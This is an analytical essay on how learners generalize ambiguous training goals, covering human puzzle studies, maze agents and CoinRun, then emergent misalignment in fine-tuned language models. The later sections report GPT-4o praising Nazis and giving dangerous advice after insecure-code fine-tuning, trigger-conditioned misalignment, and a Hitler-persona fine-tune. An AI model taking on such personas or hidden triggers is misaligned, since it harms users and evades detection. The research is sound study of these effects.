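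People were also poor judges of how many others shared their view. For each answer, participants in the first experiment estimated how many people out of 100 would agree with them. They tended to say about two-thirds, even for answers that almost nobody else gave, although their estimates rose when agreement exceeded about 80%.

A designer who checks her own training data is likely to make the same mistake. If she sees only one goal in the yellow-line mazes, she may assume that most people would see it too, and have no reason to add a yellow gem. To catch this, the members of a panel have to make the choice separately, and someone has to count their answers. Asking them whether the goal is obvious won't work, since each member may be sure of a different goal.

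### Mistakes that people share

Unlike the animal questions, which had no right answers, each of Chollet's grid puzzles has an answer that its designers intended. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 75 of these puzzles to 40 people supervised by video and 220 who worked alone online. Participants were between 18 and 35, had up to three attempts at each puzzle, and found out after each attempt whether they were right.

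| | Supervised group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of puzzles a person solved within three attempts | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| First-attempt success on the median puzzle | 69.4% | 73.9% |
| Puzzles that at least 75% of people solved at the first attempt | 37.3% | 46.7% |
| Puzzles that at least 90% of people solved at the first attempt | 8.0% | 17.3% |

The first attempt is the relevant one for the human standard, because by later attempts people know that an earlier answer was wrong. At least 90% of the online group gave the designers' answer on only 13 of the 75 puzzles, and the supervised group reached that level on only 6. The online group's success rate on individual puzzles ranged from 12% to 98%.

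These figures probably understate how often people saw the designers' rule, since someone can find the rule and then colour the wrong square. But puzzles that had bigger grids or needed more edits were no harder on average, so careless drawing is unlikely to be the main cause of wrong answers. Puzzles with more complex rules were harder.

Ahn and colleagues also looked for identical wrong grids that at least five people submitted. Random slips would rarely produce the same grid five times, so a shared wrong answer suggests that people read the examples the same way. In a puzzle about completing a rotated pattern, 54 people gave the designers' answer at the first attempt, but more gave one of three common wrong answers. On average, about 170 people attempted each puzzle, so perhaps a third of those who tried this one agreed with the designers.

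Some shared answers may come from rules that fit every example, and others from overlooking the same detail. Only a rule that fits the examples could be the intended one, but people did not state their rules, so we can't tell from the grids alone which of the two happened. Ahn and colleagues suggest that the examples in some puzzles supported "an alternative but incorrect generalization", but such a rule would be correct under the human standard if it fitted the examples and most people inferred it.

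With practice, people started drawing sooner but became slightly less accurate. Being told that an answer was wrong raised accuracy by 13 percentage points on the second attempt and another 4 on the third. Evidently, many people could find the designers' rule once they knew that their first idea had failed.

### A mug in the lounge

The people in these studies were mostly students and online volunteers. Of the 220 who solved puzzles online, nearly all were native English speakers and all were under 36. Defining the intended goal by what "people" infer leaves open whether a group like this should decide it. Much can depend on which group is chosen, as an invented case shows.

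The manager of a care home trains a robot on 200 records of someone taking the home's cups from the dining tables to the kitchen, where the home keeps them. The robot then finds a resident's own mug in the lounge. Three goals fit the records equally well, but the robot would treat the mug differently under each. Suppose the manager asks a sample of the public and a sample of residents what the goal is.

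| Possible goal | What happens to the mug | Public | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the dining tables | It stays in the lounge | 20% | 15% |
| Take used cups to the kitchen | It goes to the kitchen | 55% | 20% |
| Put things back where they belong | It goes to its owner's room | 25% | 65% |

The manager only wanted the tables clear for the next meal. If she decides what was intended, the mug stays in the lounge. If the majority of the public decides, it goes to the kitchen, and if the residents decide, it goes to its owner's room. If we go by the full spread of answers, the records have no intended goal, because no goal comes near 90% in either group, and the robot should ask what to do with the mug.

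If the manager decides, the human standard amounts to asking the designer. A court or regulator would find the public's answer more useful. Marti and colleagues mention an 1893 case in which the US Supreme Court counted the tomato as a vegetable for tax purposes because the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words, not the botanical one. But ordinary speakers have a long record of using the word "vegetable", and no such record exists for 200 entries about cups.

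The residents have to live with the robot and know more about the mug, but their answers may express what they want from the robot rather than what they infer from the records. One way to check would be to ask them what the person who compiled the records was trying to get done. If most then chose the kitchen, the original 65% would have measured what they wanted.

Pooling the two groups only moves the problem. If residents have a weight of w in the pooled result and the public has 1 − w, the owner's room beats the kitchen when

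0.25(1 − w) + 0.65w > 0.55(1 − w) + 0.20w,

which means that w has to be more than 0.4. Nothing in the records determines w. Choosing it is a decision about whose understanding should count, much like deciding who may vote.

Reporting the full spread for each group seems best, because anyone can later apply whatever weights or threshold they prefer. It also shows when the choice of people makes no difference. If 95% of both groups had chosen the kitchen, nobody would need to choose a value for w. The manager could still disagree with all of them, as in the case of the designer whose lease was about to expire.

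### Passing examples down a chain

Surveys like the one about the mug measure what people infer from one set of data. Psychologists can also measure the prior behind such inferences, using a method called iterated learning. It resembles a game in which each player passes a message to the next, and the message gradually changes to fit what the players already expect.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) sets out the procedure. Let θ be something a person has to estimate and ω an observation that depends on it. The first person sees an observation and gives an estimate. The experimenter draws a new observation from the distribution that this estimate implies and shows it to the next person, and so on. In symbols, person i sees

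ωᵢ drawn from p(ω | θᵢ₋₁), and answers with θᵢ drawn from p(θ | ωᵢ).

If everyone has the same prior and reasons by Bayes' theorem, the distribution of estimates far along the chain matches the prior, whatever the starting point. This follows from the theory of Gibbs sampling, a statistical method that draws two linked quantities in turn, each given the latest value of the other.

A version using the yellow-line maze is small enough to check by hand. Suppose each person sees one rewarded object and says whether the goal is "line" or "yellow", and a computer then picks an object that fits the answer. Half the time it picks a yellow line, which fits both goals. Otherwise it picks an object that fits only the goal named, which is a red line for "line" or a yellow gem for "yellow". Suppose also that everyone starts out 80% sure the goal is "line" and says "line" with a probability equal to their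 belief that it is the goal.

After someone says "line", the next person says "yellow" only if the object is ambiguous and they choose the less likely goal, which has a probability of ½ × 20% = 10%. After someone says "yellow", the next person says "line" with a probability of ½ × 80% = 40%. If many chains all begin with "yellow", the share of people saying "line" is 40% at the first step, then 60%, 70% and 75%, approaching 80%. At 80% the share stops changing, because the 10% of "line" chains that switch to "yellow" and the 40% of "yellow" chains that switch to "line" are each 8% of the total.

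The result is people's prior, which nobody had to report. But the calculation depends on people giving each goal in proportion to how likely they think it is. If they always gave the goal they thought more likely, every chain would eventually reach "line" and stay there, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that their prior for "line" was 100%.

Iterated learning also depends on a shared prior, which the studies above give reason to doubt. Suppose 80% of people were almost certain of "line" before seeing anything, and 20% were almost certain of "yellow". If each step used a new person chosen at random, the chains would settle at about 80% "line", just as they would if everyone were 80% sure of it. Iterated learning can't distinguish people who disagree with each other from people who are each unsure, so a researcher would also have to ask the same people repeatedly.

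*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) applied iterated learning to GPT-4. At each step, the model received data based on its previous answer and made a new prediction. Each experiment used 100 such chains. The model's weights stayed fixed, which avoided the deterioration that can occur when developers repeatedly train models on their own output. Researchers have used iterated learning to estimate what language models expect about proportions, everyday quantities and the strength of causes.

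The result can be read as GPT-4's prior only if in-context learning is treated as a form of Bayesian inference, an assumption the paper states. The experiments by Si and colleagues give some reason for caution, since text-davinci-002 kept labelling reviews by sentiment even when half the examples contradicted that rule. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* examines another part of the assumption, whether a model varies its answers in line with its beliefs or settles on one answer. If it settles on one, a prior of 51% could look like 100%.

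## Experiments on models alone: which goal they learn and what changes it

Researchers can train the same neural network hundreds of times and change one detail at a time, which they can't do with people. They can therefore describe the biases that compete with the human one quite precisely. In the yellow-line maze, the agent went for a yellow gem over a red line, so it seemed to generalize by colour.

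### One colour channel

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a reason to doubt that reading. The original game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line in about half and the gem in only 20%, so an agent that went for the gem often had no visible line to choose instead.

Researchers built a simpler maze with pure colours and clearly visible shapes, trained over 1,000 agents in it and ran more than 10 million test episodes. In one experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, a number that sets the network's starting weights and selects its training levels. Most still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green instead of red, many went for the line while others went for the gem.

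This happens because computers store a picture as three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in the red and green channels and low values in the blue one, so an agent can find a yellow line using either red or green. Against a black background, the channel it uses determines which test objects it can see.

| Channel the agent relies on | Yellow gem | Red line | Green line |
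|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Green | Visible | Invisible | Visible |

To an agent that relies on the green channel, a green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training. When the researchers offered a red line and a green line on a black background, the agents split about evenly between them. These agents had learned a goal closer to "reach what is bright in this channel" than to "reach yellow things", and few people would think of that goal.

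The explanation is incomplete. An agent's preference between the green and red lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line against black, which is visible in just one color channel, and expected them to all generalize the same way. But these agents also split about evenly when offered a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers can't explain why.

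In these experiments, the same network and training procedure produced different goals when only the random seed changed. This makes it difficult to define the right generalization as whichever one the network naturally learns, as someone who rejects the human standard might want to do.

### Training on one object, then another

Large AI systems go through several stages of training, and a goal learned in one stage may persist through the next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with 298 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, and most then learned to reach another. Some mazes also contained a distractor object that gave no reward.

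Each test put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. Four colours and six shapes made 24 objects and 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Some of the colours and shapes had never been the goal in training.

Nothing in training rewarded consistent choices between such pairs, but the agents made them anyway. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that the agent would choose A over B with probability

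P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A)).

The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. When near-ties were excluded, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object 89.73% of the time. The agents therefore had something like a ranking of goals, which they applied to objects they had never encountered.

Shape usually influenced the ranking more than colour, but this depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross mostly went for crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly went for red things. Black mattered least, probably because the walls were black too.

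Agents often kept the goals they learned in the first stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage taught the agent less about the new feature. For instance, when an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross, the second stage strengthened its preference for red but created only a weak preference for crosses.

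The learner's training data include every stage, so applying the human standard here would mean showing people the blue diamonds as well as the red crosses, in order. They might well conclude that the designer had changed her mind and now wanted only red crosses, but the agent's training gave it no reason to drop the earlier goal.

### Simulating how a preference forms

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training alone, using a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. An object is a list φ with a 1 for each feature it has, such as "red" or "cross", and a 0 for every other feature. Its value to the agent is

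V(φ) = φ · Sw,

where S is a table, the same for all agents, that sets how quickly training changes the value of each feature and how far the change spreads to other features. The simulation adjusts w in small steps, each in the direction that most improves performance on the training goal, until the goal's value reaches a fixed level. The second stage starts from wherever the first one ended.

The simulation reproduces this persistence. With Brown and Young's fitted values, training on red crosses lowers the value of blue diamonds by only about 8% as much as it raises the value of red crosses. The preference for crosses is weak after red diamonds because red is already valuable, so a red cross starts close to the required level and the value of "cross" rises little. Psychologists have found the same effect in animals. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about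 a tone that is then presented with the light.

For an agent that starts with no preferences and trains on a goal φ, the value of another object φ′ is

V(φ′) = V(φ) · (φ′ · Mφ) / (φ · Mφ), with M = SSᵀ.

M works as a table of similarities between features. The percentages below apply this formula to Brown and Young's fitted values of M.

| Trained on | Value of the same shape in blue | Value of a red ring |
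|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 63% of the training goal's value | 25% |
| Red diamond | 42% | 47% |

The formula reproduces the difference between the two agents. It predicts that the first will go for the blue cross and that the second will favor the red ring by a narrow margin.

In a harder test, Brown and Young fitted the method only to agents trained in one stage, then used it to predict the choices of agents trained in two. The average error was 0.19, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.38 for treating every outcome as equally likely. A version that considered only the last stage had an error of 0.26, so earlier training matters. The order of the stages matters less, since a version that ignored it had an error of 0.20.

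The main weakness is that Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed. Given the results with the green line, it would be useful to know how often a second seed would have changed the ranking. Brown and Young argue that the many combinations of goals partly make up for using only one seed.

### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

The two studies used different images, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. Yellow is bright in both the red and green channels, so agents trained on a yellow line could learn to rely on either channel, and some then missed the red line. Brown and Young's red, blue and green each use one channel. Their objects also fill cells of 16 × 16 pixels, while those in the original maze often shrank to between one and four pixels, which leaves little shape to learn.

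The colour of the floor may also affect which goal an agent learns. Brown and Young's agents had to find black objects, so the floor can't have been black. If it was white, a red cross and a blue cross would look like the same dark cross in the green channel, and an agent that relied on that channel would follow shape whatever the colour. Neither study tested this explanation.

Cotra's remark that neural networks usually go by colour is therefore too general. If people go by shape, as she expects, most of Brown and Young's agents would agree with them about a red cross. But that agreement could be due to the particular pictures used, and it would not extend to the red diamond.

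### An agent that keeps both goals

When the training data fit two goals, an agent can keep both as candidates. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on the usual levels of *CoinRun*, with the coin at the far right, then let it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere and no rewards. An algorithm called ACE compared images from the new levels with those that had and hadn't earned a reward in training. It produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

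The researchers tried two ways of using the two candidate reward functions. In the first, a "prudent" agent maximized their average. In the second, a person looked at two pictures, one typical of a high score under each candidate, and chose the one that showed success. The agent then trained on the matching reward function. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
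|---|---|
| Always moves right, sometimes jumping | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Pursues both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| Pursues the goal a person chose | 71.70% |

The first row matters because an agent that heads right will often hit the coin by accident. Ordinary training added less than 4 percentage points to that row's rate. Pursuing both candidate goals added about 10, and having a person choose between them added another 6. The best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

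Pursuing both goals worked because an agent can get the coin on its way to the end. The care-home robot can't put the mug in both the kitchen and its owner's room, so it would have to ask.

Asking avoids having to assume that people would agree, and if the designer answers, it doesn't rely on the human standard at all. But an inductive bias still determines which candidates she sees. If ACE had produced "move right" and "reach the wall", neither picture would have shown what she wanted. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't check why it found the two goals that people care about among the countless others that fit the training data.

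### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

The same question arises with fine-tuned language models. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for code. The code always contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

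*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% for eight selected questions and 6% for a set of 48 chosen in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rates shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

Training on secure code did not cause broad misalignment. In a second control, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Since the code was the same, the difference had to come from what the requests implied about the assistant's reasons for writing it.

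### Did the model draw a conclusion about the author?

A human reader who noticed the flaws would wonder who wrote the code and why. The reader would conclude that the writer was probably malicious if they had hidden the flaws in a beginner's program, but not if they had written the same code for a security class. Betley and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for their control, saying that with the teaching requests, malice is no longer needed to explain what the assistant did.

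In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, a member of the team, explains why the effect might spread beyond code. The text that models learn from contains few characters who would sabotage Python programs but are otherwise kind and honest. Generally malicious characters are more common. Like "grue" in the earlier discussion, the narrow character fits the data as well as the malicious one but starts with a lower prior.

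Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general villain is 100 times as probable as the narrow one before fine-tuning. The 6,000 examples fit both equally well, so the odds stay at 100 to 1. If the training data also includes ordinary helpful conversations, each 10 times as likely to come from the narrow villain, then two of them make the odds even, and three make the odds 10 to 1 in favour of the narrow villain.

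A model trained on a mix of harmful and harmless data can behave well on ordinary questions but give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles the harmful data. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat. It gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate rose to 25% when a prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings. In another experiment, they mixed ordinary recipes with fish recipes that contained poison. The model was harmless on general questions, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

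*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) provides further support. The researchers put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example, and the model was far less misaligned when they tested it without the sentence. If the prompt already accounts for the bad code in the examples, the model has less to learn about its usual character. A similarly worded prompt that didn't mention any fault in the code didn't have this benefit.

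Other results fit this account badly. Tan and colleagues also trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned. Few readers would suspect a person with these tastes of malice. Evans suggests that recommending terrible films may be the worst a malicious character can do when asked about taste, but this sounds like an explanation one could find only after seeing the result.

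The teaching data used as a control can also produce misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these data, and it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the questions were framed as part of preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. A reader who accepted the teaching purpose would not have inferred a malicious character from the data, either in a class setting or outside it.

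Timing also makes the comparison with people awkward. A person might form an opinion of the author after a few dozen examples, but Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that emergent misalignment appears late in training, when the model has nearly finished learning the narrow task, and that stopping early often avoids it. Only 2 of the 12 open models they tested became misaligned consistently across seeds.

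Nadaf looked for the inference inside a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read the same text after a prompt that called the speaker reckless and after one that called the speaker careful, and Nadaf recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects, which suggests that the model already had a general representation of a reckless speaker. Blocking this representation during a harmful fine-tune reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random part of the same size had no effect. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the misaligned answers may have disappeared only because the model didn't learn from the fine-tune.

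In the same model, the first training step on insecure code pushed it towards harmful answers slightly more than the first step on the teaching version did. After full training, the difference was absent or reversed. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explaining such results by treating models as people, and recommends studying how the training data relate to what the model already represents. The comparison with people does fail in one respect, whatever happens inside the model. A person who concludes that a villain wrote some code doesn't start answering questions as the villain would, but a language model learns by predicting what an author will write next, so inferring more about the author also changes what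 it writes.

### Old bird names and Hitler's tastes

Harmless data can have similar effects. In the interview, Evans describes training a model to name birds using names that were common in the 19th century but are no longer used. When asked about a recent invention, the model might mention the electric telegraph, and it sometimes expressed 19th-century views about women. The researchers found this by accident, and it happens with only some models.

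The same researchers produced another case on purpose by fine-tuning a model on 90 facts from Adolf Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner, written as the assistant's answers about itself. No single fact identifies Hitler, and none is about politics. After fine-tuning, the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views.

The human standard may give different results for these two cases, although they look equally strange. Many people who read all 90 answers would recognize Hitler and conclude that the goal was to answer as he would. If so, the model's political answers fit the intended goal, even if they were unwelcome. People who read the bird names would more likely infer "use old names for birds" than "behave as if it were 1850". No one seems to have asked people what goal they would infer from either dataset, so both guesses need testing.

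### What researchers expected

Before publishing the insecure-code result, the team described the experiment to researchers who hadn't seen the outcome and asked them to predict it. Evans calls this a little survey and says people did not expect the result. Some readers later called the result obvious. *on emergent misalignment* quotes Evans's reply to one of them, which cites the survey, and adds that most people who claimed to have expected the result were misremembering.

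Both reactions make sense. The result is easy to understand once someone mentions a villain, but before that, a model that writes insecure code and is otherwise the same assistant seems at least as natural an outcome. Since the experts surveyed failed to predict the result, a designer's sense of what her data suggest is a poor guide to what a model will learn from them, and she can't count on noticing bad generalizations in advance.

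It is much weaker evidence about the human standard, because the team asked for a prediction of how the model would behave. A researcher could read the 6,000 examples, correctly conclude that their author wanted to sabotage beginners, and still wrongly predict that a model trained on them would behave well in unrelated conversations.

### Three questions about one set of data

A company might buy the 6,000 examples to improve its coding assistant without noticing the flaws. There would then be three separate questions: what the designer wanted, what people would infer from the data, and what people predict the model will learn. The answers in the first two rows are guesses.

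| Question | How to find out | Answer for the insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| What did the designer want? | Ask her | Code that works and is safe |
| What would people infer from the data? | Show them the examples and ask for the goal | Hide flaws in users' programs |
| What do people predict the model will learn? | Describe the training and ask for a forecast | No broad change in character |

GPT-4o's behaviour didn't match the designer's intention, the human standard or the forecast. A model that only wrote insecure code would still have gone wrong by the designer's intention, but it would have generalized correctly by the human standard, under which the error would be the praise for Nazis. The forecast doesn't define what counts as an error by the model, because a mismatch means the forecaster was wrong.

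Forecasts can also improve without changing what people infer from the training data. Brown and Young's simulation predicts an agent's choices from similarities a network learned, not from how people interpret the mazes. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Someone using such tools might confidently forecast that training a model on insecure code would lead it to praise Nazis, and would still deny that this was the intended goal.

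An experimenter who tests the human standard has to word the question carefully, because people may expect the agent to do something other than what they think it was trained to do. If she shows people the yellow-line mazes and asks, "Where will the agent go?", someone who has read about colour channels may say the gem while believing that the goal was to reach lines. "What was the agent supposed to reach?" is a better question, although people who know the designer may then report what the designer wanted. To learn what people infer from the data alone, the experimenter would have to ask people who know neither the designer nor how such agents usually behave.
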